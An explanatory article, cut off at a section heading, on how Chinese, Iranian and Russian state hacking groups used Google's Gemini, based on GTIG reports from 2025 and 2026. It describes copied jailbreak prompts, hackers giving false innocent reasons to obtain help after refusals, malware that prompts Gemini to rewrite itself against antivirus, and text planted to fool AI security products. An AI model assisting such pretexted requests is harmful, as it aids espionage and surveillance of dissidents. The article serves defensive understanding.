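# Chinese, Iranian and Russian State Hackers' Use of Google's Gemini

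## State-backed hacking groups, the stages of an attack and what Google can see

Gemini is Google's family of AI language models and the chatbot that runs on them. In *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, dated 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the company's team that tracks hacking groups, covered state-backed actors from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. It reported that state-backed hackers were using Gemini for everyday work at every stage of an attack. GTIG said they used it to research targets, write and translate deceptive messages, code, examine software flaws and solve problems inside networks they had already broken into. It called language models "essential tools" for government-backed attackers, but judged that none of these attackers had gained a breakthrough capability, meaning one that fundamentally alters the threat landscape.

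Both statements can be true if Gemini speeds hackers up without letting them do anything new. GTIG calls this a productivity gain, meaning that hackers can do a known task faster, more often or with less skill. Whether the evidence supports such a reassuring conclusion depends largely on how much of the hackers' work Google can see.

### The groups and their names

A state-backed group is a hacking team that works for a government or alongside one. The industry calls such a group an "advanced persistent threat", or APT, a term that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) uses for government-backed espionage and for destructive attacks on computer networks. As an example of this persistence, *APT41 Has Arisen From the DUST* (Stokkel, Gerlings and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese group that broke into shipping, media, technology and car companies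 and kept its access to many of them for long periods from 2023 onwards.

Analysts seldom know which individuals are behind an attack. They start by grouping related traces into clusters, using evidence such as internet addresses and domain names that turn up in more than one break-in. *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023) calls this tactical attribution. From a cluster, analysts can build a profile of how the attackers behave and what they want. They name a sponsor only after that, if at all. A group's name is a label for a body of evidence, and it can change as the evidence grows. Mandiant, the security firm whose analysts are now part of GTIG, gives early-stage clusters the prefix UNC (for "uncategorized") and also uses the provisional prefix TEMP. It tracked the hackers behind the 2020 SolarWinds compromise as UNC2452, and merged that cluster into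 the Russian group APT29 only many months later.

Analysts attribute attacks with varying levels of confidence. As Collier and Ronis point out, an analyst may be sure that a Russian state sponsor was behind an operation but much less sure which Russian team carried it out. *Suspected Attribution*, a page of Google Threat Intelligence's customer documentation, uses "Confirmed" for full confidence, "Suspected" for moderate or high confidence, and "Possible Association" for low confidence. The public reports use similar hedges. In February 2026, GTIG described Gemini activity as "likely associated with" APT41, which was weaker wording than it used for other Chinese groups.

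One group ends up with several names because different organisations discover parts of it independently. Each security firm sees different victims and groups the activity differently, so two names rarely cover exactly the same activity. Careless matching adds to the confusion. Collier and Ronis cite "Winnti", a name that different firms applied to so many things that it lost most of its meaning. Google's own teams also used different names for one Iranian group. Mandiant called it APT42, while the Threat Analysis Group, which together with Mandiant became GTIG, called it CALANQUE.

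On 24 July 2026 GTIG began to replace both systems with a single one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) gives each group a two-word name, in which the second word marks the group's origin or type: CASTLE for China, ION for Iran, RELIC for Russia. Early-stage clusters keep their UNC numbers. APT42 became CALANQUE ION, a name Google was using by September 2026, as Ynet's *Google: Iran expanding AI use in cyberattacks and influence operations* shows. GTIG's reports from before July 2026 use the older names.

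Seven groups matter most to the record of state hackers' use of Gemini. Published information about their victims is uneven. For APT31 it comes from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Public Sector Edition* (2025), for APT41 from Stokkel and colleagues, and for APT42 from the entry *APT42* in Malpedia, a catalogue that the German research organisation Fraunhofer maintains. GTIG's February 2026 account of UNC795 describes how the group worked but names no victims.

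| Group | Google's name since July 2026 | Country | Usual or recent targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT31 | TIDE CASTLE | China | US government agencies and contractors |
| APT41 | SPIRE CASTLE | China | Shipping, media, technology and car companies in Europe and Asia |
| UNC795 | None listed | China | Not stated |
| TEMP.Hex | BASIN CASTLE | China | People in Pakistan; research on separatist organisations |
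| APT42 | CALANQUE ION | Iran | People and organisations of strategic interest to the Iranian government |
| TEMP.Zagros (MuddyWater) | MUDDY ION | Iran | Government bodies and companies, mostly in the Middle East |
| APT28 | LAKE RELIC | Russia | Ukraine, among others |

APT42's choice of targets fits the role of the organisation it probably works for. Analysts writing for Google Cloud link the group to the intelligence organisation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which monitors foreign threats to the Islamic Republic and unrest at home.

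### An attack from start to finish

Mandiant's *Targeted attack life cycle* divides an intrusion into eight stages. Other versions exist, such as the one in GTIG's January 2025 report, which has seven stages with different boundaries. Mandiant cautions that not every attack follows its sequence. An invented case illustrates how an attack can unfold.

Suppose a government is about to negotiate fishing rights with a neighbour and wants to know the smallest quota the neighbour's fisheries ministry would accept. It asks a hacking group to find out. The group begins with *initial reconnaissance*, learning who works on the talks, who advises them and what systems the ministry uses. Much of this is public, and a chatbot could summarise the press coverage, translate the ministry's staff pages and explain who reports to whom.

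One common route to the *initial compromise* is phishing, which relies on a person making a mistake. The group poses as a conference organiser, writes to a junior adviser and attaches an event programme that carries malicious software. A chatbot could make the invitation read as though a native speaker had written it, then translate the adviser's reply. The other common route is through a vulnerability, a flaw in software that faces the internet. An exploit is the code or method that takes advantage of the flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. If a flaw is already public, a chatbot could explain the security notice.

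After the adviser opens the attachment, the group has to *establish a foothold*, which means keeping its software running and in contact with a server the group controls. Hackers call this arrangement command and control, or C2. Like other software, it breaks, and a chatbot could explain the error messages. The adviser's account can open very few files, so the attackers then *escalate privileges* by getting hold of an account with wider rights, such as an administrator's. A chatbot could explain how office networks assign those rights, as any textbook for administrators does.

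The attackers then look around, a stage called *internal reconnaissance*. They find folder names in a language none of them reads and a records system none of them has used, and a chatbot could help with both. As they *move laterally* from the adviser's laptop to the chief negotiator's, they have the same questions about connecting computers that IT staff ask every day. To *maintain presence*, they set up another way in, in case someone discovers the first, and they may want a chatbot to explain the manual for the ministry's remote-access service. They *complete the mission* when they copy the draft negotiating position out of the network. A chatbot could advise on moving large files, then translate and summarise the draft. Everything the group does after getting in is called post-compromise activity.

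Hardly any of these requests would look odd coming from a diplomat, a student or a network administrator. According to the 11 May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, real hackers' most common use of language models is for research and troubleshooting, as it is for other users. Google therefore often can't identify a hacker from the text of a request and has to find out who is asking by other means.

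### How Google knows who is asking

GTIG already tracks the hacking groups and their infrastructure using what its January 2025 report calls "a wide variety of technical signals". It looks for the same signals in activity on Google's own services, and a match can tie a Gemini account to one of the groups. For the report, GTIG examined the prompts from such accounts using both human analysts and language models. It did not list the signals, presumably because hackers could use the list to avoid them.

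Hackers sometimes include information in their prompts that helps identify them. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025), MuddyWater asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's own control server. GTIG also uses evidence from outside Gemini, and its May 2026 report drew partly on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins and partly on GTIG's own research. In February 2026, GTIG wrote that it had begun to see direct and indirect links between what groups asked Gemini and what they did in the real world. This is progress, because a prompt alone shows at most what someone had in mind.

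Google's view still has large gaps. An account that GTIG cannot link to a group stays out of the record of state use, whatever its owner asks Gemini. In May 2026, GTIG described how hackers seek anonymous access to premium models through intermediary software, automated registration and constant replacement of accounts. The record probably leans towards groups that Google already knew well and that took little care to hide, and any count of groups in it is a minimum.

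Gemini's logs do not show what hackers do with other companies' models. When GTIG found little Russian use of Gemini in January 2025, it could only suggest possible reasons. Russian groups might have been avoiding Western platforms for fear of monitoring, using Russian products, running models on their own machines, or favouring another Western model. Later that year, GTIG examined malware that APT28 was using against Ukraine and found that it accessed the AI model Qwen through Hugging Face, a platform for openly available models.

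Models that hackers run privately are even harder to observe, since no AI company handles the requests. Ynet, reporting on Google's September 2026 findings, describes a Chinese group, UNC6508, that installed open-source models inside cloud systems it had broken into. This let the group use the victim's computing power and avoid some of the monitoring that commercial providers apply. GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, evidently thinks his team sees only part of hackers' AI use. ITPro quoted him that month in the headline *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

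Google can read Gemini's answers but often cannot tell whether anyone used them. TEMP.Hex, for instance, used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on people in Pakistan. GTIG saw no direct targeting as a result, though the group's campaign soon included similar people in Pakistan among its targets. The research may have contributed to that targeting, or the group may have been pursuing those people anyway. The same report describes propaganda operators who asked Gemini for articles and other material, but GTIG had not found that material in circulation. Google's limited view also restricts what GTIG can conclude about breakthroughs, because a group could make one using another company's model and leave no trace in Gemini.

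### What Google does about it

During a conversation with a hacker, Gemini may give a safety response, which is either a refusal or an answer with only general, harmless information. According to GTIG, when APT41 asked about the systems that Gemini runs on, Gemini gave publicly available details and explained that the rest was secret. Safety responses are weak because the hackers' requests are ordinary, and a filter based only on the words of a request can't reliably distinguish a hacker from someone with an innocent purpose. In November 2025, GTIG described a China-linked hacker who was refused, gave an innocent reason for asking and then got useful help. GTIG added that the same prompts would have been benign from someone for whom the reason was true.

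Closing accounts avoids that difficulty because it depends on who is asking, so Google can cut off a known group even if all its questions look harmless. Once GTIG has tied activity to a group, Google disables the accounts and projects involved. (A project is the workspace through which a developer's software sends requests to Gemini.) But Google often closes the accounts only after Gemini has answered, and a group that can get new accounts can come back.

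GTIG also passes its findings to Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, which uses them to strengthen Gemini's classifiers and the model itself. The classifiers are programs that identify abusive requests or answers so that the service can block them. Changes to the model alter how Gemini responds even when a classifier blocks nothing. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, a short notice from May 2026, lists classifiers, "in-model protections" and account closures as the company's defences for Gemini.

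Improvements to the classifiers and the model change the service for every user, so they can affect even hackers whom GTIG has never identified. They can also get in the way of the student and the network administrator, and in November 2025 GTIG acknowledged that it has to balance usability against security. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well it does this. GTIG wrote in February 2026 that the changes enable Gemini to refuse this kind of help in future, but it gave no figures for how often Gemini refused the groups before or after the changes.

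## January 2025: Google's first account of state hackers on Gemini

In January 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that much of the discussion about hackers misusing AI was still theoretical. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) similarly argues that researchers had put great effort into studying capabilities that never became practical threats.

Microsoft and OpenAI had already made some real cases public on 14 February 2024. They described five state-backed groups that had used OpenAI's models, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly wanted to look up public information, translate, find errors in code and do simple programming. OpenAI closed their accounts and judged that its models offered attackers "only limited, incremental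 capabilities". Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) calls AI "another productivity tool" for attackers and gives more detail on each group. The Iranian group had asked for phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the hackers had built. The Russian group, which Google calls APT28, had asked about satellite communications and radar imaging.

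GTIG's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* followed on 29 January 2025 and covered many more groups. GTIG studied how known hacking groups and propaganda operations had used the Gemini web application, the chatbot that people open in a browser, so the study would not have covered a hacking tool that sent its own requests to Gemini. A Google spokesperson said the research took place during 2024, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*.

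GTIG looked for two kinds of misuse. Hackers might use a model for help with a task, such as writing code or a phishing message. They might also instruct a model to carry out a harmful action itself, such as finding someone's private data and sending it out. In the overwhelming majority of cases GTIG saw, hackers used Gemini for help with a task.

### Counting the groups

GTIG found that hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, but it published counts for only four of them. It counted more than 20 groups from China, more than 10 from Iran, nine from North Korea and three from Russia.

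News outlets reported different totals from these figures. SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* gives the lower one, while The Hacker News reported over 57. The Hacker News almost certainly included propaganda groups. The four national counts of hacking groups add up to at least 42, and GTIG separately counted 15 propaganda groups, which makes 57. SC Media also attributed its total to at least 20 countries, but China, Iran, North Korea and Russia alone account for more than 40 groups. If each of the other countries had even one group, there would be about 60 or more hacking groups.

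These counts don't measure how much each group used Gemini, which varied widely. Iranian hackers used it the most, although China had roughly twice as many groups. A group could be counted after asking a few harmless questions, and GTIG thought that most of the limited Russian use was benign. GTIG gave no totals for prompts or accounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the heaviest users sent hundreds of prompts or hundreds of thousands.

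### Iran: phishing, known flaws and military research

The group APT42 accounted for more than 30% of the Iranian hackers' Gemini use. GTIG saw it research individual policy and defence experts, as well as organisations that interested it. The group also used Gemini to write material on cybersecurity themes and tailor it to a US defence organisation. It asked for translations in fluent English.

This fits how APT42 breaks in. As The Hacker News noted, Mandiant had reported in May 2024 that the group posed as journalists and event organisers to approach campaign groups, academics, lawyers and activists. This requires knowing the victim's field and writing like a professional. Gemini could help with both, although GTIG did not report whether any of the resulting text reached a victim.

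APT42 also researched vulnerabilities that were already public. It asked Gemini for a list of critical ones from 2023, and looked into flaws in products from the network equipment maker MikroTik and the software suppliers Apereo and Atlassian. Old flaws remain useful to attackers because many organisations are slow to install fixes. It is unclear how much of the group's Gemini use this research made up. GTIG wrote that the "majority of APT42's efforts" went into known vulnerabilities, but elsewhere described the group's Gemini use as focused on phishing. SC Media took "efforts" to mean everything the group did on Gemini, but GTIG may have meant only the group's vulnerability research.

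APT42 asked Gemini for help preparing a training course on how red teams (security staff who attack their own organisation to test its defences) can use AI tools. GTIG took this as a sign that APT42 was studying how to use AI in its own attacks.

Much of the other Iranian activity looked like military intelligence research. Hackers asked about jamming satellite signals and F-35 fighter jets, about particular models of drone and how to stop them, and about Israel's missile defences. APT42 used Gemini to make sense of public information on defence systems, including American aerospace technology, and to follow trends in China's defence industry. Iranian groups also researched foreign governments and individual dissidents, and translated texts into Farsi, Hebrew and English. A state can use answers like these without breaking into anything, so GTIG's figures for Iranian use probably include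 a good deal of ordinary intelligence work by hackers.

Iranian hackers asked Gemini for scripts to copy the contents of websites, help with error messages, and code to record the IP address and browser of anyone who visited a page. They also researched how to extract messages, contacts and account details from Android phones.

### China: the questions of an IT administrator

GTIG compared Chinese groups' use of Gemini to that of an IT administrator trying to streamline, troubleshoot or automate routine tasks. The comparison best fits the groups' questions about networks they had already entered or hoped to enter.

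One group asked Gemini how to digitally sign a Microsoft Outlook plug-in and install it on every computer without users noticing. It also asked how to read Windows event logs remotely, find administrators' network addresses, and add a certificate it had made itself to Active Directory, which manages accounts and computers in many office networks. An administrator rolling out new software might ask the same questions, but an intruder can use a signature to make malicious software look trustworthy, event logs to see who has signed in and from where, and an administrator's computer to gain broader access rights.

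These questions would be useful to someone who controls a network or expects to soon. GTIG concluded that many of the Chinese groups' scripting requests were meant to help them move deeper into a network after breaking in. But it named no victims and did not report whether the group ever installed its plug-in.

Chinese hackers also asked how to record passwords on software that manages a company's virtual servers, how to upload large files to Microsoft's OneDrive storage service, and why Chinese characters came out garbled in a file-sharing tool. One group needed help with Impacket, a set of programs for working with network protocols that security professionals use every day. GTIG wrote that the context made the malicious purpose clear but did not describe that context, so readers have to trust GTIG's identification of the user.

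Chinese groups also used Gemini to study possible targets. They researched the US military and US-based IT companies, collected the US government's IP address ranges, and tried to understand public information about US intelligence personnel. They also sought the domain names of targets in eight countries, most of them government agencies. An attacker needs such addresses and names to work out which of a target's machines face the internet. Most of this information can be found without AI, though more slowly.

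The groups also had Gemini explain unfamiliar technology, including a type of database and a malicious script. A hacker who finds an unfamiliar database in a victim's network may need to learn how to search it before stealing anything.

### What Gemini refused

Some hackers tried to get past Gemini's safeguards with a "jailbreak", a prompt meant to make a model do what its developers trained it not to do. GTIG saw only a handful of attempts, all crude. Some hackers copied published jailbreak prompts and added their own request at the end, and Gemini declined. Others reworded a refused request or sent it again, which also failed.

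GTIG described several exchanges closely enough to show where Gemini stopped helping.

| Who asked | Request | Gemini's response |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed group, using a copied jailbreak | Code in the Python language to convert text from one encoding to another | Supplied the code |
| The same group | The same code in another language, VBScript | Safety response |
| The same group, using a different copied jailbreak | A tool for flooding a website with traffic until it fails | Safety response, after which the group gave up |
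| A Chinese group | Help taking apart Carbon Black, a product that detects intruders on computers | No success for the group |
| A North Korean group | Code to record from a webcam | Several versions of the code |
| A North Korean group | Code to detect whether a program is running on a virtual machine | Short pieces of code for simple checks |

Gemini refused to create the attack tool, whose purpose was obvious, and helped with small tasks that had innocent uses. Its refusals were not entirely consistent. Converting text between encodings is as harmless in VBScript as in the other language, so Gemini may have refused because malware authors often use VBScript, or because of the conversation as a whole.

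The last two rows are harder to reconcile with GTIG's statement that Gemini gave hackers neither malware nor anything else they could plausibly have used in a successful attack. Webcam recording is a standard function of spyware. Malware often checks whether it is running in a virtual machine, because analysts use them to examine suspicious programs, and it can hide its malicious behavior if it detects one. GTIG made the statement while discussing attempts to abuse Google's own products, in which hackers sought help with phishing Gmail users, stealing data from the Chrome browser and bypassing account verification. The statement is consistent with the two rows if it covers only those attempts, but too strong if it covers everything Gemini gave the groups.

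Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, agreed with GTIG's general picture in comments to TechTarget but pointed out that hackers readily use models to write code that is not malicious in itself, such as code for reading Windows event logs. Such code speeds up their operations without breaking the model's rules.

The failed jailbreaks are weak evidence about how well Gemini would resist a determined attacker, because GTIG saw no original or persistent attempts to manipulate the model. The groups may have lacked the skill or seen little reason to try harder when ordinary questions got them useful answers.

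### Faster work with known techniques

GTIG concluded that AI let hackers "move faster and at higher volume" but saw no sign of them developing novel capabilities. It compared language models to Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits, and Cobalt Strike, commercial software for controlling machines during a simulated attack. Security testers use both tools, and hackers use them for real break-ins. GTIG said AI gives skilled hackers a similar framework and also helps less skilled ones learn, build tools and adopt existing techniques sooner.

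The comparison to a ready-made toolkit makes the conclusion less reassuring, because a toolkit that contains nothing new to experts can still let a weak group do things it could not do before. GTIG measured novelty against what was already public. It told TechTarget that the hackers had been researching "existing and previously published techniques", and that their vulnerability research had focused on flaws that others had reported. By that standard, a group that first learned how to move through a network from Gemini would have gained nothing novel, even though the skill was new to that group.

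GTIG also published no estimate of how much time Gemini saved and no comparison of how many attacks a group launched before and after it started using the chatbot. The gains in speed and volume are an inference from the kinds of help the hackers sought. The inference is reasonable, since programmers and translators in other jobs use chatbots to save time, but the size of the gains is unknown.

There was little evidence that the conversations led to attacks. The clearest connection GTIG reported involved a North Korean group that asked Gemini about organisations it had also tried to attack in phishing and malware campaigns, which Google had detected and disrupted. This confirms that the group was interested in those organisations, but does not establish that Gemini's answers helped it target them.

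Google had something to gain from a reassuring conclusion. The findings reflected well on Gemini's safeguards, and Google released them on the same day as a set of recommendations for policymakers, according to its *AI and security* (2025). In Google's *AI and the future of national security*, published with them, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, cited the lack of novel capabilities as evidence that "the defenders are still ahead — for now" and called for industry and government to work together to keep that lead.

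Other companies saw much the same thing. Sergey Shykevich, who manages threat intelligence at the security company Check Point, told TechTarget that hackers were mainly using AI to streamline their daily work, and that his company had found no sophisticated or previously unseen malware resulting from it. Check Point sells protection against hackers, so it has little reason to play down the threat. Microsoft and OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier from activity on OpenAI's models, so the pattern was not limited to Gemini.

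Google held to its view through the spring. In April 2025, Joyce (2025), a vice president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that AI was making existing phases of an attack more efficient and that much of the discussion could feel "overly alarmist". GTIG had been more guarded about the future in January. It wrote then that current language models "on their own" were unlikely to give hackers breakthrough capabilities, but it expected the threat to change as hackers adopted new models and AI agents, systems in which a model carries out a series of actions with little human direction.

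## November 2025: Gemini use across whole intrusions

On 5 November 2025, nine months after its first account, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were now deploying new kinds of AI-enabled malware in real operations and no longer using AI "just for productivity gains".

This malware queries a language model for instructions while running on a victim's computer. Ordinary malware carries its instructions with it, so security products can learn to recognise them. Malware that gets its instructions from a model carries less that those products could recognise.

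GTIG based the announcement on five programs, but only two, QUIETVAULT and PROMPTSTEAL, clearly fit it. QUIETVAULT steals software developers' credentials and uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. The Russian group APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, and the program relied on the model Qwen, not Gemini. GTIG had also seen FRUITSHELL in real operations, but described it only as containing text meant to fool AI-based security products. PROMPTLOCK was a proof of concept by engineers at New York University, according to The Register's *Attackers abuse Gemini AI to develop 'Thinking Robot' malware* (2025).

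The fifth program, PROMPTFLUX, prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. PROMPTFLUX was unfinished and could not break into anything, and GTIG did not attribute it to any state. Tony Gee, a security consultant interviewed in *AI Autopsy* (O'Flaherty, 2025), said it did not work, because Gemini lacks the knowledge to evade antivirus software.

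Google's other publications that day used more cautious wording. Joyce wrote that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware, and a short summary from Google (2025) also described the activity as experimenting. This wording fits the five programs as a group better than GTIG's does.

None of the state-backed groups in the update used Gemini in this way. GTIG described most of them in the same terms it had used in January. After describing a suspected Chinese actor, a North Korean group and APT42, it repeated that their activity resembled its earlier findings on "productivity vs. novel capabilities". It introduced APT41's requests with its January comparison to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike. The claim of a new phase therefore has little bearing on state hackers' use of Gemini.

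GTIG did not use the word "novel" consistently, though. It put another North Korean group, UNC4899, under the heading "Attempting to develop novel capabilities with AI", but described the group using Gemini for coding, research into exploits and work on its tools. Other groups had asked Gemini for much the same help.

### Two Chinese groups, from research to data theft

The bigger change since January was that GTIG could follow more of an intrusion. Its January account mostly described separate requests, but in November it traced two unnamed Chinese groups through nearly every stage of an attack. One worked partly in cloud systems, which are computers rented from a provider, and the other concentrated on email servers. GTIG called the email group "China-nexus" and the cloud group only "suspected China-nexus", which signals less confidence.

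| Part of the intrusion | What the cloud group wanted help with | What the email group wanted help with |
|---|---|---|
| Studying targets | Details of specific targets | Diplomacy and politics in Asia, Africa and Europe |
| Getting in | Phishing techniques; attacking a database server | Phishing by email and text message; known flaws in email servers |
| Reaching further | Cloud credentials; unfamiliar server software; Macs | Weaknesses in systems it had already entered |
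| Keeping control | Restricting which computers could connect to a server | A control system that ran through the messaging app WeChat |
| Taking data | Searching mailboxes; copying files to cloud storage | Stealing email; packing up recent files and sending them out |

The cloud group attacked Windows computers, but it also worked on systems that GTIG thought were unfamiliar to the group. These included vSphere, which runs many virtual computers on shared hardware, and Kubernetes, which manages software spread over many machines. Gemini helped the group identify Kubernetes systems and generated commands for listing what was running on them.

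The group also had access tokens (temporary credentials) for virtual computers rented from Amazon, and it used Gemini to research what it could do with them. Because the tokens expire, quick answers are very useful to an intruder. GTIG presumed that the group wanted to get deeper into a victim's systems or steal data.

GTIG classed this help as a productivity gain, although the help also let the group attempt work on unfamiliar kinds of systems. GTIG did not report whether the group succeeded on any of them.

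The email group's requests were more ambitious. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's (GTIG) chart of its activity, the group wanted a script to find government email servers with known flaws, and it worked on improving published exploit code and on attacking such servers in bulk. It also sought help with malware in five programming languages. Some of its work suggested that it wanted to track people as well as break into networks. It worked on a tool for detecting nearby Bluetooth devices, researched how to get more location information from phones' Bluetooth signals, and fixed code that GTIG thought was part of a system for controlling malware on Android phones.

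These cases are better evidence of intrusions than almost anything in the January account. The cloud group already held credentials. The email group asked about a system it had broken into, and GTIG thought its questions about passwords and other credentials suggested that it had remote access to several organisations. The email group also researched flaws in a VMware product for managing virtual servers, and GTIG thought the group probably needed immediate help after breaking into such a system.

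Still, GTIG inferred much of this from the hackers' questions, and qualified many of its inferences with "likely" or "presumably". It named no victims and did not say what either group stole. GTIG described hackers who asked Gemini for advice but ran the intrusions themselves. By contrast, Anthropic disclosed later that month that Chinese hackers had got its model Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign.

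### APT41's control software

APT41's requests covered a much smaller part of an attack. Throughout August 2025, the group sought help with C++ and Go code for several tools, including a command-and-control framework that the group called OSSTUN.

APT41 also asked for help with obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but is hard for analysts and security products to read. It asked about two obfuscation libraries that anyone can download. Hackers have good reason to want both, since security companies study well-known control frameworks and design their products to detect them.

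GTIG did not say how useful Gemini's answers were or whether APT41 used OSSTUN against anyone. APT41 had long attacked phones and desktop computers, so it had little need for a chatbot to learn the basics of malware. The most likely benefit was time saved on fixing bugs.

### APT42's tool for searching personal data

APT42 continued to use Gemini to write phishing messages. The group often posed as people from well-known think tanks and used event invitations or geopolitical discussions as bait. It also used Gemini to translate specialised texts and continue its research into Israeli defence.

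APT42 tried to develop and test a new tool, a "Data Processing Agent", with Gemini's help. The tool was meant to turn questions in ordinary language into queries in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. A model needs information about a database's structure to write such queries, so APT42 gave Gemini the schemas, which describe the tables and what each column holds, for several types of data.

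According to GTIG, the tool was supposed to use sensitive personal data to answer questions such as who owns a phone number, where a person has travelled, and which people share some attribute. GTIG closed the accounts, but did not report where the data came from, how many people it covered or whether the tool ever worked.

The technique was not new, since businesses use similar tools to search their sales records. But a working version of APT42's tool would matter for surveillance because intelligence officers who cannot write SQL could run searches themselves, instead of asking a specialist each time. An officer could start with a number from a dissident's phone, identify its owner, look up the owner's journeys and find out who else had made them. Searches that had been too much trouble for a minor suspect would become routine.

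The Record, summarising earlier research by Mandiant, reported that APT42's Android malware could track victims' locations, read their text messages and record their calls.

A leak made public around the same time suggests what an Iranian agency might do with a tool like this. Iran International's *Charming Kitten exposed*, published on 21 November 2025, describes the Revolutionary Guards hacking unit Department 40 and its database, Kashef ("Revealer"). Kashef combined phone records, flight histories and location data on journalists, embassy staff, dual nationals and others. It alerted agents when two phone numbers of interest appeared in the same place. Internal documents listed "the collection of intelligence for assassination operations" among the unit's tasks, although in many cases the unit did not appear to intend physical harm.

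Google has not connected APT42's tool to Kashef. The case for a connection is that Iran International identifies Department 40 with Charming Kitten, and the internet intelligence company DomainTools treats that name as another label for the cluster Google calls APT42. But such names rarely match exactly, as the first section explained. Iran International is also an opposition outlet, as Ynet's *Iran's 'Department 40'* notes, and it relied on leaked documents and an unnamed source.

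If the connection is real, it supports GTIG's "productivity" classification. The third version of Kashef went into operation in June 2022, before Google had a public chatbot, so the unit could already combine these records without a language model. Gemini would have made an existing system easier to use. That could still put the people in the database in more danger, because the classification describes how new a technique is rather than how much harm it can do.

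### MuddyWater gives away its own server

The Iranian group MuddyWater, which Google then tracked as TEMP.Zagros, made the most useful mistake in the November account. MITRE ATT&CK's *MuddyWater* (2018), an entry in a public catalogue of hackers' methods, describes the group as part of Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security, so it is separate from APT42, which probably works for the Revolutionary Guards.

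MuddyWater usually gets in by phishing, often from hijacked business email accounts whose addresses the victim may trust. According to GTIG, the group had relied on public tools once inside but was now writing its own, including a Python control server and web shells, which are small programs that let an attacker run commands on a web server.

The group used Gemini for research to support this work, and some of its requests triggered safety responses. The group also asked Gemini for help with a script that was part of the group's system for controlling its victims' computers. The script waited for encrypted messages, decrypted them and carried out the commands inside, such as transferring a file.

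The script's code contained the domain name of the group's control server and the encryption key, so Google received both with the rest of the text. Defenders can use a domain name to block the server and look for other computers that have contacted it, and a key may let them read messages they have intercepted. GTIG did not say exactly how it used either, but wrote that the exposure helped it disrupt MuddyWater's wider campaign and gave it a direct view of the group's tools and infrastructure. Google also disabled the group's accounts.

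The episode shows the risk a hacker takes by using a model hosted on the provider's computers, since the provider receives everything the user types. Search queries also reveal a user's interests, but getting the most helpful answers from a chatbot requires revealing more. Someone who wants it to find a fault in a program, for example, usually has to hand over the program. The cloud group's tokens and the email group's questions about credentials gave Google similar clues about where those groups had been.

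A more careful group could have removed the domain and the key first, although the remaining code might still have resembled malware that analysts already knew. MuddyWater has been careless elsewhere too. In early 2026 the security company Group-IB found a MuddyWater server with a folder of hacking tools open to anyone. It also obtained the code of a control server and a record of the commands used to set it up. So some of the exposure in the Gemini case may be due to MuddyWater's habits more than to a weakness common to all hackers who use chatbots.

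Hackers can avoid the risk by running an open model on their own machines. They lose access to the best commercial models, but they also escape the provider's safeguards. In Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), Billy Leonard, a technical lead at GTIG, warned that although Google can add protections to Gemini, hackers who download an open model may be able to weaken the protections that came with it.

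MuddyWater began a new campaign soon after Google's disruption, mostly against organisations and people in the Middle East and North Africa. Group-IB first saw it on 26 January 2026 and found that it used several new malicious programs. One of them had emojis in its debugging messages. People rarely write such messages with emojis, so Group-IB concluded that an AI model had probably produced parts of the code, and noted that this fitted Google's finding. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reported AI-assisted methods in the group's malware development.

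Emojis do not show which model was used, so Gemini may have had nothing to do with this code. It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the group's progress. GTIG called the move to custom malware "an evolution in the group's capability", but according to MITRE ATT&CK, MuddyWater has also developed its own Python tools, so it was probably extending a skill it already had.

### The same question from a student

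Some of the hackers in the November account gave false, innocent reasons for their requests, and sometimes they got help. Honest users could have asked the same questions. A security student has to learn how intruders exploit a flaw, as does the administrator who has to fix it. A company may also hire testers to carry out a whole intrusion, and their questions could cover every row of the table above.

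The problem is worse because hackers are rare. Suppose that a million innocent people and a hundred state hackers ask a chatbot about software flaws in a month, and that a filter stops 99% of the hackers and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else. It would stop 99 hackers and 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it stopped would be a hacker. A filter that reads only a single message would probably be far less accurate than this one.

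A provider can judge a user's intent better by looking at more than one message. No single request from the email group proves much, but few students research diplomacy, look for vulnerable government email servers and then ask how to send stolen messages to another machine. Joyce wrote that one hacker used the same false reason for several weeks, which gave Google a long history to examine. But a hacker who keeps changing accounts leaves less history on each one, and someone hired to test security may leave a history similar to a hacker's. In those cases, Google depends on evidence from outside the conversation, such as a link between the account and a server that GTIG already associates with a group.

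## February 2026: researching targets and writing phishing messages

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published its next report on 12 February 2026, ahead of the Munich Security Conference, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* noted. The report covered the last three months of 2025. Two of its cases show the strength of the links GTIG had begun to see between Gemini use and real operations.

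Parts of the report cover activity unrelated to governments, such as criminals using and selling AI tools, and companies and researchers querying Gemini in bulk to copy its abilities. The report also describes HONESTCUE, malware that used Gemini to write some of its code while it ran. GTIG has not linked it to any known group and suspects a single developer or a small team with limited skill.

### From Gemini searches to phishing targets

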